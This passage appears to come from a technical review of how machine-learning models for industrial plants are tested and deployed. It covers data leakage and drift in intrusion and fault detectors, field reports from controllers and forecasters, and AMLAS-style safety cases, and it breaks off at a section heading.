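Intrusion detectors monitor the messages between a plant's controllers, sensors and pumps for signs of tampering. Researchers have often trained them on recordings that contain both normal traffic and labelled attacks, then tested them on a random sample of the same recordings. Every kind of attack in the test therefore also occurs in the training data. Detectors tested this way have reached detection rates above 99%.

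*A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) measured how well three published detectors flag kinds of attack that are missing from their training data. The detectors were a random forest, which combines many decision trees; a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between normal and malicious traffic; and a recurrent neural network. The data came from a public recording of a gas pipeline system with one pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. The recording contains 274,628 network packets, about 22% of them from attacks, which fall into 35 types and seven categories. For each category in turn, the team removed all of its packets from the training data, retrained the detectors and counted how many of that category's packets they still flagged.

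The random forest detected 97.8% of packets carrying commands that change the controller's settings when that category was included in training, and 2.2% when it was left out. For commands that change the state of the equipment, the neural network's detection rate fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Kus and colleagues summarise the results as detection rates of 3.2% to 14.7% for some types of attack, although their detailed results include the 2.2% figure.

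The random test hides this because it contains no unseen attacks. If a fraction *u* of the attacks in service are new, and a detector catches 97.8% of familiar attacks and 2.2% of new ones, its overall detection rate is

0.978(1 − u) + 0.022u = 0.978 − 0.956u.

A random split sets *u* to zero. If a quarter of real attacks were new, the rate would be about 74%. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, would not reveal this either. It barely changed in the experiment, and usually rose slightly for the random forest, because missed attacks don't count against it.

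Some unseen attacks were still easy to detect. One category uses message codes that never occur in normal traffic, and the random forest and the neural network flagged almost all of it without having trained on it. But another category in the training data uses similar codes. When the researchers trained the detectors on one category at a time, detection mostly carried over between categories with such an overlap. The detectors also tended to catch physically absurd false pressure readings, but they missed many that stayed within the normal range unless the training data included similar examples. Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors had mainly learned the signatures of particular attacks.

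This evidence is four years old and comes from one dataset and three detectors. The team wanted to test more detectors and contacted the researchers behind four other publications, but received only one reply, a refusal. When the team rebuilt those detectors themselves, they could not reproduce the published results.

### Training on normal data alone

Anomaly detectors trained only on normal operation avoid this problem, because their training data contains no attacks and a random split can't leak attack types into it. However, Kus and colleagues say these detectors generally find fewer attacks and raise more false alarms. Work from 2026 gives a better idea of how many more false alarms they raise.

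Most of that work uses SWaT, a small but fully functional water-treatment plant built for security research. The best-known recording, from 2015, has seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 41 staged attacks. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, trained a neural network on the normal days and set its alarm threshold so that about 1 in 1,000 normal ten-second intervals would trigger a false alarm, or one every 2.8 hours. On normal data from the same plant in 2017, the rate rose to around 1 in 100, or three to four false alarms an hour. The same few sensors kept causing them, so the researchers are confident that the plant's normal readings had drifted, though they did not look for the physical cause.

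They then recalibrated the threshold on the 2017 data and separately trained a new model on them. Both steps kept false alarms down on recordings from 2019, but neither model detected the 2019 attacks effectively. Those recordings last about four hours each and contain only five or six attacks on the physical process, so they are better evidence about false alarms than about detection.

Readings can also shift considerably within a single benchmark. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, scored the prediction errors of five detectors on SWaT with one common measure of how unusual an error is. They set each threshold to flag 1% of the normal training data. In the test recording, four of the detectors flagged 93% to 95% of attack records, but also 78% to 80% of normal records. The fifth, GeCo, flagged 69% of attack records and only 1.3% of normal records.

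The effect of drift varies greatly between detectors, and also between plants. On HAI, a different industrial testbed, Shi and colleagues found no persistent rise in the errors of any of the five detectors. Operators who want to know their plant's false-alarm rate need normal data recorded later than the training data, because a random split would hide the drift.

Even a test that respects time can mislead if it counts the wrong thing. Researchers usually report the F1 score, which combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of attack records that a detector flags:

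F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Koistinen and colleagues point out that a single long attack in the 2015 recording dominates this score. They put its share of all attack records at more than 40% in one passage and about 60% in another. A detector that found only this attack and raised no false alarms would score 0.57 at a 40% share and 0.75 at 60%. The table shows some of their results from the plant's physical sensors, with the false-alarm rate converted to alarms per hour.

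| Detector | F1 | False alarms per hour | Attacks detected, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.24 | 310 | 33 |
| Autoencoder | 0.72 | 1 | 5 |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.71 | 6 | 6 |
| Their network, threshold chosen for F1 | 0.77 | 1.4 | 15 |
| Their network, threshold set by false-alarm rate | 0.03 | 0.4 | 20 |

The autoencoder, a network that tries to reproduce its input and flags inputs it copies poorly, comes within 0.05 of the best F1 score while finding a third as many attacks. The network in the last row raises an alarm when its anomaly score jumps, then leaves most of the attack's remaining records unflagged. Its F1 score is therefore close to zero, even though it finds the most attacks of any usable detector in the table. An operator who needs one prompt warning per attack would prefer it, but an alarm every 2.8 hours is far too many for some plants. The researchers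 cite a view that even one false alarm in six months can be excessive, which would require a rate below 1 in 1.5 million intervals.

### When the normal data aren't all normal

Training on normal data also requires someone to know which data are normal. Engineers assemble training sets from plant archives, event logs and exported files. If a label is missing, or the logged start of an event is a few minutes late, abnormal records end up among the normal ones even without an attacker. A training set built from Buncefield's archive, for example, would have included the gauge's 14 unlogged failures as normal operation.

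Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested how much such contamination matters. They trained eleven detectors on normal SWaT data, then retrained them after adding attack records mislabelled as normal, in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set. They chose these records either at random or by picking the ones most similar to average normal operation. In a third version, they instead added random noise to some of the normal records. The test data stayed clean throughout. The last column below shows each detector's clean score minus its largest loss.

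| Detector | F1, clean training data | F1, worst contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.216 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 0.200 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.200 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.746 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.768 |
| Histogram-based detector | 0.771 | 0.764 |
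| Cluster-based detector | 0.754 | 0.572 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.726 | 0.600 |

Under contamination, the five detectors with the best clean scores all ended up scoring below principal component analysis, which summarises normal operation by the main ways in which readings vary together. Principal component analysis took 1.5 seconds to train, compared with 140 for the recurrent autoencoder. Even a little contamination sharply lowered several detectors' scores. At 1%, or about 2,800 attack records among some 277,000 normal ones, the nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 0.848 to about 0.335 and the recurrent autoencoder's from 0.881 to about 0.440.

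The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from a new reading to its fifth-nearest training record, so a handful of mislabelled attack records can make a similar attack look ordinary. Principal component analysis and the histogram method summarise the whole training set, and a few thousand mislabelled records hardly change the summary. Isolation forest performed no worse with mislabelled records, but it missed 42% of attack records even when its training data were clean, so its stability is less useful than it seems. Random noise did little harm to any detector, though the researchers tried only one noise level.

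Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random for ten of the eleven detectors, which probably affects these figures in two ways. Records taken a second or so apart can end up in different sets. First, the training data include normal readings from the same days as the attacks, so the clean scores don't show how much drift would lower performance. Second, the mislabelled attack records can come from the same attacks as the test records, only seconds apart. A nearest-neighbour detector would suffer most from these near-duplicates. Contamination from an older, different attack might do less damage, but the experiment didn't test this. The long attack that distorts F1 scores probably affects this comparison too.

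### Recognising the bearing instead of the fault

Test data can also leak into training when the same machine supplies data for both. The clearest example is rolling bearings, which support the turning shafts of motors and pumps. A damaged inner ring, outer ring or ball adds a pattern to the bearing's vibration, and researchers have trained hundreds of models to recognise it. Many use recordings from Case Western Reserve University, where experimenters cut small pits into bearings, mounted them on a motor and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four loads.

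Researchers often cut these recordings into short pieces and divide the pieces at random. Others use a seemingly stricter method, training on some motor loads and testing on the rest. Both methods put the same physical bearings in the training and test sets. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* that a model can then learn to recognise each bearing and recall its fault, because each bearing's vibration has its own peculiarities and each damaged bearing in the Case Western data has only one kind of fault. This shortcut fails when maintenance staff fit a new bearing. It is an example of data leakage, a spurious link between inputs and correct answers created by the way researchers collect or divide data.

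Studies very commonly split bearing data without keeping the training and test bearings separate. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 and found that eight split the data randomly, nine split it by operating condition and one didn't describe its split. Three used only the Case Western data and reported results above 98.5%, 99.3% and 99.9%. Four earlier studies, three of them with Case Western data, compared such splits with ones that at least approximately separate the bearings. Accuracy fell from near 100% to around 40% to 60% when the bearings were separated, depending on the set-up.

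Holding back some bearings leaves fewer to train on, which could in itself make a model do worse. The earlier studies could not rule this out. Vieira and colleagues therefore tested the same trained model on both familiar and new bearings, changing only the test set.

Their simulated version shows the effect most clearly because the best possible accuracy is known. Each of 48 imaginary bearings has three measurements that respond to a fault. These average 1.5 in a faulty bearing and 0 in a healthy one, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The best rule averages the three and calls the bearing faulty above 0.75. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1/√3, so the rule is right with probability

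Φ(0.75 × √3) = Φ(1.30) ≈ 0.903,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. No honest method can beat 90.3%. But each bearing also has a measurement that identifies it and has nothing to do with faults. When the test contained familiar bearings, a logistic regression scored above 90.3%, which is possible only because it had memorised bearings. It also appeared to be better than a small decision tree. On new bearings, the tree was the better model once the training data included at least four bearings, so the leaky test would have led an engineer to choose the wrong one.

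Vieira and colleagues kept the real Case Western bearings apart and scored models by AUROC, the probability that a recording with a given fault gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 50%. A random forest with hand-picked vibration features reached 85.1%, and a neural network working on the raw signal reached 63.2%. These scores aren't comparable with the accuracies above. If the random forest were set to catch 90% of faults, it would falsely flag an inner-ring fault in 27% of recordings without one, an outer-ring fault in 42% and a ball fault in 35%. A plant could hardly use a monitor with so many false alarms.

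On a dataset from the University of Ottawa with 20 bearings, each recorded both healthy and damaged, the best model reached 93.1% on new bearings. Scores rose when the researchers trained on more bearings, even though they kept the total number of training samples about the same. A few studies of a third dataset, from Paderborn University, report strong results, including one accuracy of 98.3%, apparently using different bearings for training and testing. Vieira and colleagues followed the published instructions but could not reproduce these results.

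### The same product under a different lamp

Developers of inspection systems also usually train a detector on images of flawless parts and have it mark whatever looks different. A new lamp makes even flawless parts look different. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, 2025) presents a benchmark that can measure this effect. It covers eight kinds of scene, including glass vials, which bend light, and sheet metal, which reflects it. MVTec, the company that distributes the benchmark, provides one test set under regular lighting and another that shows the same scenes under varied lighting, so a difference between the two scores comes from the light and not from harder defects.

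*SuperAD* (2025), a paper on a competing method, reports that the AU-PRO score of a detector called MSFlow fell by 51.1% from the regular to the mixed lighting. A factory that tested MSFlow only under its usual lamps would not have seen this drop. AU-PRO measures how fully a detector marks each defective region, here while marking at most 5% of good pixels by mistake.

*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares two versions of another detector on the same benchmark, and which version lost less under one lighting change depended on the score. For deciding whether an image contains a defect, the first version lost 5.07 points of AUROC and the second lost 1.72. For marking where the defect is, the first lost 4.28 points of AU-PRO and the second lost 9.26. A production line that only rejects bad parts would do better with the second version, while one that sends a robot to grind off the defect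 might need the first. These differences are uncertain because the researchers trained each version once and each comparison used only 4 to 12 normal images per product. The same lighting label can also mean different changes for different products.

Some researchers simulate changed conditions, which takes less work than photographing them. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, 2025) describes a test that alters each image with one or two of three kinds of change: camera motion and quality, simulated with blur or noise; lighting, with altered colours or shadows; and camera position, with rotation, cropping or a change of perspective. However, the program picks the changes separately for each image, whereas an ageing lamp shifts every image in the same direction. Altering colours also can't move a reflection across a curved metal surface. Real photographs can capture that movement, and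 *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) uses photographs taken under ten lighting set-ups and from several angles, with the glare and underexposed areas left in.

### Deciding what to hold out

Vieira and colleagues state that, for a sound test, the split between training and test data should mirror how the model will be used. Engineers can list what will be new when the model enters service and keep whole examples of it out of training.

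| What will be new in service | What to keep entirely out of training |
|---|---|
| A different plant | All records from at least one plant |
| A replacement machine or part | All records from some machines or parts, at every load and speed |
| Later operation of the same plant | The most recent months |
| A fault or attack nobody has recorded | Every example of one type, for each type in turn |
| A new lamp or camera | All images from one lighting or camera set-up |

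Engineers also have to split the data before doing anything else with it. If they use the full dataset to calculate the averages for scaling the readings, fill in missing values or choose the most useful inputs, information from the test set gets into the model. The same happens if they try twenty models on the test set and report the best.

The rule doesn't always require the hardest split. If a model will only ever monitor one large turbine, and engineers will retrain it whenever they replace a bearing, testing it on later data from that turbine is the right choice. Holding out other machines would measure its performance on equipment it will never monitor. When a plant faces several changes, it is normally better to test them one at a time. If engineers hold out a site and a fault type together and the error triples, they won't know which of the two caused the increase.

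If maintenance crews will replace a machine's bearings, a model for that machine has to work on bearings that were not in its training data. Vieira and colleagues test this on the Case Western data with 18 damaged bearings, one for each combination of three fault types, three pit sizes and two positions on the motor. For each fault type and position, they train on two of the three bearings and test on the third, which gives 12 bearings for training and 6 for testing. Each bearing's recordings at all four loads go in the same set.

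The healthy bearings are harder to divide between training and test data because there are only two, one at each end of the motor. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) warns that dividing recordings from the fully healthy motor in any way causes leakage.

Vieira and colleagues avoid the problem that the 2024 study describes by leaving those recordings out. They take their healthy examples from the undamaged end of the motor when the other end has a fault. They then train on the healthy bearing from one end and test on the healthy bearing from the other. Of 144 recordings, they use 72 for training and 36 for testing. They don't use the other 36, because each would put a healthy bearing in the wrong set.

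The resulting test is fair but small. If a model detected the faults in all six damaged test bearings, engineers could say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 39% of such bearings, since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. If they rotated the split so that each of the 18 bearings was tested once, and the model still missed none, that figure would fall to about 15%.

All the bearings also ran on a single test rig, and the experimenters made every fault with a machine tool. The original Paderborn study found that models trained on artificial damage did poorly on bearings that had failed through use. A plant would therefore have to hold out naturally worn bearings from its own machines for testing, and collecting enough of them may take years.

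## What deployed systems and surveys of operators show

Deployed models are exposed to worn parts, drifting sensors and changing seasons that researchers would otherwise have to simulate. Researchers could therefore use field reports to answer questions that they cannot settle with laboratory data. But few such reports exist, and most come from the companies that built or bought the system.

### Two valves on a distillation column

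ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Conventional controllers could not do this, partly because rain and snow can change the air temperature suddenly.

In January 2022 a learned controller took over both valves. Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that supplied it, announced with the plant's owner that the controller had run the column for 35 days and that every product met the required standard. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year, and that ENEOS then adopted the controller permanently. The latest account is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control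 of a chemical plant*, a trade-press article produced with Yokogawa's support. In it Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, says the controller has now worked for more than four years without model-related problems.

The developers trained the controller by reinforcement learning on a simulator. Engineers then checked its behaviour on past and live data, and for six months operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The controller began moving the valves itself only after that. Fixed rules still limit its actions, the plant's alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch it off.

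The companies report that the controller cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this is 40% of the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it isn't a saving on the plant's total consumption.

Yokogawa also calls the controller robust. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the year, and the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. These are real shifts, and the controller has been in service far longer than most experiments last. But the announcements contain no error figures for different conditions and no description of the modifications, so outsiders can't calculate a degradation ratio or judge how severe the shifts were.

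If "model-related problems" included every dangerous error, four years without one would support, at 95% confidence, a rate below 0.75 a year (3/4). That is a respectable record for a controller that saves steam, but a safety function in continuous use at SIL 1, the lowest level, may fail dangerously at most about once in 11 years. ENEOS does not require the model to meet such a target, because the interlocks provide the safety functions.

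The column was also a favourable place to try machine learning. Sakura says the team wanted a process that needed frequent operator action and had a clear objective, useful data and worthwhile savings, and that it left conventional controllers in place where they worked well. This was sensible engineering, but because the team selected a favourable column, its success there is weak evidence that the approach would work on others.

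### Cooling data centres and buildings

From 2016, Google's data-centre cooling system recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of around 40% in cooling energy. By August 2018, a successor was adjusting the equipment directly at several data centres.

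*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), written on behalf of Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, describes the successor. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict the energy use of different combinations of actions. The system discards actions that break its safety limits or whose predicted effects are too uncertain, then picks the option with the lowest predicted energy use. A local controller checks the choice against its own limits before carrying it out, and staff can return to conventional rules at any time.

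Over nine months, the improvement in energy efficiency over the historical baseline rose from 12% to about 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to additional training data. Weather may explain part of it, because the published graph starts in September and one operator praised how the system used winter conditions. The engineers had confined the system to a narrow operating range for safety, which may be why it saved less than the earlier 40%.

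Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison in a later trial, reported in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, to test a related controller at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based program ran the chillers on alternate days. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

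The learned controller used 9% less energy than Trane's program on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. These savings are much smaller than Google's, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the sites differ. Trane's program was also a stronger baseline than a historical average, since engineers had tuned it before the trial.

The controller could change 12 settings, including which equipment ran. It had to keep its actions within 59 limits, which it could guarantee. Another 24 limits applied to later sensor readings, which it could only predict. It broke some of these limits about as often as the rule-based program did, and the team found that some had been too tight for either to meet.

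Luo and colleagues report that temperature sensors drifted for months, then jumped when someone recalibrated them. Chillers lost efficiency as dirt built up and regained it after cleaning. The team retrained the model every day, and it learned to compensate for some of the sensor errors. Its savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment had little capacity to spare.

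An ordinary accuracy test would have missed one early fault. The model predicted energy use well, but its predictions often did not depend on the settings it was supposed to choose. The rule-based program had hardly varied those settings, so the historical data contained little information about their effect. The researchers exposed the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected.

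*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the two trials field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout. It does not count the data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source, although Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one used there. Both systems are learned controllers of real equipment, whether or not the data centres used reinforcement learning.

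### When electricity demand changed overnight

Companies rarely publish how badly a model in regular use has failed, but researchers at EDF, France's main electricity provider, did so for the 2020 lockdown. EDF forecasts demand mostly with generalised additive models, which add up separate fitted curves for influences such as temperature, time of year and the previous day's demand.

Such models work as long as people respond to the weather and the calendar as they did before. In March 2020 French demand dropped, and its daily pattern on weekdays began to look like a Saturday's. Demand was now different for the same weekday and temperature, a change known as concept shift.

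*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) compares a standard model, fitted to data from 2012 to August 2019, with several adaptive versions. The table gives average errors as a percentage of demand.

| Model | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
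| Standard | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Adaptive, lockdown not marked | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Adaptive, lockdown marked | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mix of forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The standard model's error grew 3.5-fold in the first month. The adaptive versions in the second and third rows use a Kalman filter, which slightly corrects the weight of each curve after every new observation. In the third row, the researchers also marked the start of the lockdown as a break, so that the filter would make much larger corrections from then on. Marking the break accounted for almost half of the total improvement in the first month, and a person had to supply the date.

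Italy had locked down a week earlier, so the researchers also tried adjusting the French model to match the change in Italian demand. On the first two days of the French lockdown, this reduced the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and from mid-April the adjusted model's error was almost twice the standard model's. Operators who correct a model for a sudden shift therefore have to keep checking whether the correction still helps.

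The weighted mix did best in both lockdown periods. It included a crude forecast that treated every day as a Saturday. On its own, that forecast had an error of 6.09% in the first month, but adding it cut the mix's error from 3.01% to 2.54% because it was too low while the other forecasts were too high.

These results are retrospective, and the researchers used observed temperatures. A real forecaster would have had only predictions, so errors in service would probably have been larger. In practice, EDF's experts had to correct the standard forecasts by hand. Adapting is also harder over longer horizons, where recent demand is less useful as a guide. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) examined such forecasts for France and Germany and found that drops in demand during lockdowns were hard to capture accurately, even when the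 model had the lockdown dates.

### Cables under the seabed and stock in the rain

*Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, 2026) studies an operation in which a remotely operated trencher buries the cables between offshore wind turbines. The trencher loosens the sand with water jets while an arm pushes the cable down. If the force becomes too great, the arm retracts to protect the cable, which may then lie too shallow and need a costly second pass.

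Scaramuzza and Tamburri built a model that warns of sudden rises in the arm's load up to three minutes ahead. The front tools sit about 15 metres ahead of the arm, so at 250 metres an hour the arm reaches the same ground 3.6 minutes later. The model is a 32-kilobyte logistic regression that runs on a small chip. They always trained it on earlier cables and tested it on the next one. The model had an AUROC of 0.84, where guessing would give 0.5.

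Building engineers' knowledge of the process into the model roughly halved false alarms at the same detection rate. The paper doesn't give the absolute number of false alarms, so operators can't tell how many to expect in a shift. From replaying old recordings, the researchers also estimate that the model's advice would have cut unproductive time by 11%, and they call for a live trial to check this.

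The AUROC of 0.84 comes from a wind farm with 42 cables, mostly in uniform sand. The two factors confirmed there also predicted load peaks at a second site, which had 11 cables in harder and more varied soil. The researchers report no AUROC for the second site and claim only that their method carries over, not the fitted numbers. This is encouraging evidence about which inputs to use, but it doesn't show how well the original model would perform in new soil.

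The study found no consistent effect of faster trenching on load peaks, although experts had expected faster trenching to cause them. Scaramuzza and Tamburri suggest that crews speed up only when conditions are good, which would keep the danger from showing in the data. A controller trained on such plant records could learn that speed is harmless and accelerate in bad ground as well.

Air Liquide, an industrial gas company, counts outdoor stock with cameras and a model trained mainly on sunny daytime images. The counts became less accurate at night and in bad weather, when the images differed from the training data. IRT SystemX's *Boosting AI model performance in adverse conditions* (2025) describes a program that cleans each image, for instance by removing raindrops, before the model receives it. According to IRT SystemX, the French research institute that developed the program, it halved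 the counting error at night and raised accuracy above 98%. Air Liquide now uses it in production.

If accuracy means 100% minus the counting error, the model was already about 96% accurate at night. The institute doesn't define accuracy or state how many images it tested, and it gives no figures for rain or snow. Still, the case shows that a plant can sometimes reduce the effect of a shift by correcting the inputs, without retraining the model.

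### What the surveys count

Case studies can't show how common learned models are in industry. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, asked about AI use in a 2026 survey on AI threats to industrial control systems. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure about another 26%.

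If the operational deployments were the whole 37%, about 10% of all organisations would have AI that could write to control systems, or up to 19% if every unsure answer meant yes. Both shares would be smaller if SANS left pilots out of the second question. "AI" may include software other than learned models, and writing data to a control system does not necessarily move a valve.

The survey's most useful finding may be respondents' uncertainty about whether their systems can send commands. A typical system combines an AI platform, a cloud host and equipment from an automation vendor, and according to the survey report, no single party documents whether the combination can do so. Without that documentation, a plant can't tell whether a wrong output would only appear on a screen or also reach the machinery.

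It is hard to judge how precise these percentages are because SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), the public announcement of the results, gives neither the number of respondents nor how SANS recruited them. If 100 respondents had answered the question about writing to control systems, the 95% margin of error on the 26% would be about 9 percentage points. With 30, it would be about 16. A large sample would not correct for bias in who chose to answer. The security company OPSWAT, which GovEvents lists as a sponsor of the presentation, also supplied one of its two speakers.

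A separate 2026 SANS survey shows how much answers can depend on the respondent's job. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that every security chief who responded expected their plant to keep running if its office computer systems were compromised, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. Among 696 practitioners, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34% said they partly could, and 40% didn't know.

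These figures suggest that a company should test a manual fallback before relying on it, especially if a model has been in control for years. They don't show that ENEOS's operators would be unable to resume control of their two valves, because losing central control is much worse than switching off one model.

A third survey, by Takepoint Research, covered AI for cybersecurity, not process control, and its sponsors sell industrial cybersecurity products. One sponsor, Nozomi Networks (2026), announced that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning such AI. That figure includes organisations that only have plans, so it is a poor guide to how many have used it in service. Only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one security function, and only 11.9% had formally reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation.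 The announcement doesn't give the sample size.

None of these figures measures how often a deployed model was wrong. The surveys give a rough idea of how many companies use AI, but they can't correct for companies choosing which successes and failures to publish.

### Failures that stay private

A supplier gains customers by announcing a success. Yokogawa, for example, began selling its learned controllers as a service about a month before it announced that ENEOS had permanently adopted one. A company that switches off a disappointing controller has little reason to announce it, and doing so could embarrass the company in front of customers and regulators.

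Suppose 100 plants try a learned controller and 80 succeed. If companies publish half of the successes and 1 in 20 of the failures, readers will find 40 successes and one failure, an apparent success rate of 98%. If only 20 plants succeed and companies publish at the same rates, readers will find ten successes and four failures, or 71%. The published record still looks favourable, although the true success rate has fallen from 80% to 20%. If companies publish no failures at all, the apparent rate is 100% in both cases, so readers can't use it to estimate the true rate.

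Published successes still show what is possible. The ENEOS column shows that a learned controller can run one chemical process for years within conventional safeguards, but nobody can estimate from it how many similar projects engineers abandoned in the simulator or during the six months of review.

Selection also affects the numbers within each success story, because companies choose the baseline, period and measure, usually after seeing the results. A company can honestly report a saving of 30% over past performance or one of 9% over a well-tuned rival system on alternate days, but the second is much harder to inflate. If companies announced their trials and measures in advance, readers could count the trials that never produced a result.

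Researchers without a commercial interest seem more willing to publish disappointing results. The team in Darmstadt reported that its heating controller performed significantly worse on real equipment than in simulation. Luo and colleagues had a commercial interest, but they also published their constraint violations and failed assumptions. An engineer planning a similar system would learn more from those details than from the reported savings.

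### Scoring robot models against a fixed list

One way to reduce this bias is to rate every available model against the same requirements, including those that its developers would prefer not to advertise. Kube and colleagues did this in their review of general-purpose robot models. Two of the three researchers work at Siemens, which sells factory automation. The team derived its criteria from publications about industrial use and applied every criterion to every model, which required 48,276 judgements. A language model helped make them, and the researchers checked the procedure against expert opinions.

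The industrial maturity of these models has been called "limited and uneven". Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, which cover safety, real-time response, reliable perception, integration cost, and support from the surrounding hardware and software. These models were usually strong in only a few areas. A robot that picks up parts well in a demonstration could still fail several of the criteria.

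The review bases its ratings on published work, so a model may miss a criterion either because it lacks the ability or because its developers never reported a test. Newer models may already do better, since the number of publications rose most sharply in 2025. Counting criteria also gives a missing emergency stop the same weight as a missing convenience feature, unless the factory weights them differently.

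## How a learned model is justified and kept safe in service

Suppose the fuel depot fits larger pumps that raise the example tank's maximum filling rate from 1,200 to 2,400 cubic metres an hour. The depot wants to run them at full speed while the tank has room and slow them down as it nears full. It buys a learned model that recommends a filling rate every five minutes, and an operator accepts or rejects each recommendation. The depot needs to show that the model is safe enough before anyone uses it.

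An operator can justify a learned model with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For example, a depot that uses a model to recommend how fast to fill a tank might claim that the model never recommends full speed when the tank is nearly full, and offer 500 test fills as evidence. The depot would then have to explain why those fills resemble future ones, and a critic could reject that explanation while accepting every test result.

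*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building a safety case. An earlier survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), covered four of the stages: data, training, verification and deployment. AMLAS adds two at the start, which connect the model to the hazards of the plant. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system, the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

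### From the hazard to a requirement

The first stage starts with the hazard, here an overflow, and does not consider machine learning. At full flow the fuel rises 8 centimetres a minute, which gives the trip only half the time it needs. The flow must therefore be back down to 1,200 cubic metres an hour by the time the level reaches 19.52 metres, where the ordinary shut-off begins.

Slowing the pumps takes time too. Allow five minutes for it, and assume the worst, that the flow doesn't drop until the end of them. Each recommendation also stays in force for five minutes. Any rate above 1,200 must therefore satisfy

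level + 10 × (rise per minute) ≤ 19.52 metres.

At full speed the level can rise 80 centimetres in those ten minutes, so the model may recommend full speed only while the tank is below 18.72 metres.

The evidence at this stage is the hazard analysis and the timing. AMLAS assumes both are right and leaves their proof to the safety case for the whole plant. If the pumps really took eight minutes to slow down, every later test would check the model against the wrong limit.

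The depot may also want to count the operator as a safeguard. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to allow for automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. The depot could measure this by mixing wrong recommendations into simulator exercises. If operators accepted nine in ten of the wrong recommendations, the depot could not rely much on operators in its safety case.

The second stage turns the limit into measurable requirements, including ones for performance and robustness. Suppose the depot fills the tank 100 times a year and tolerates one dangerous recommendation a century, or 1 in 10,000 fills. It might require the same rate when the gauge is wrong by up to 10 centimetres. The requirement has to state the size of the error because AMLAS describes robustness as performing well on inputs that are "different but similar" to the training data, and developers could argue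 that readings with a larger error aren't similar.

Experts can check the requirements by reviewing them or by simulating a model that meets them perfectly. In this example, a simulation could show that if the gauge reads half a metre low, a model that meets every requirement can still recommend full speed at a true level of 19.22 metres. Ten minutes later the fuel could reach 20.02 metres, which is over the rim. Even a trip with its own sensor would act too late to prevent the spill.

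### Operating domain, data and training

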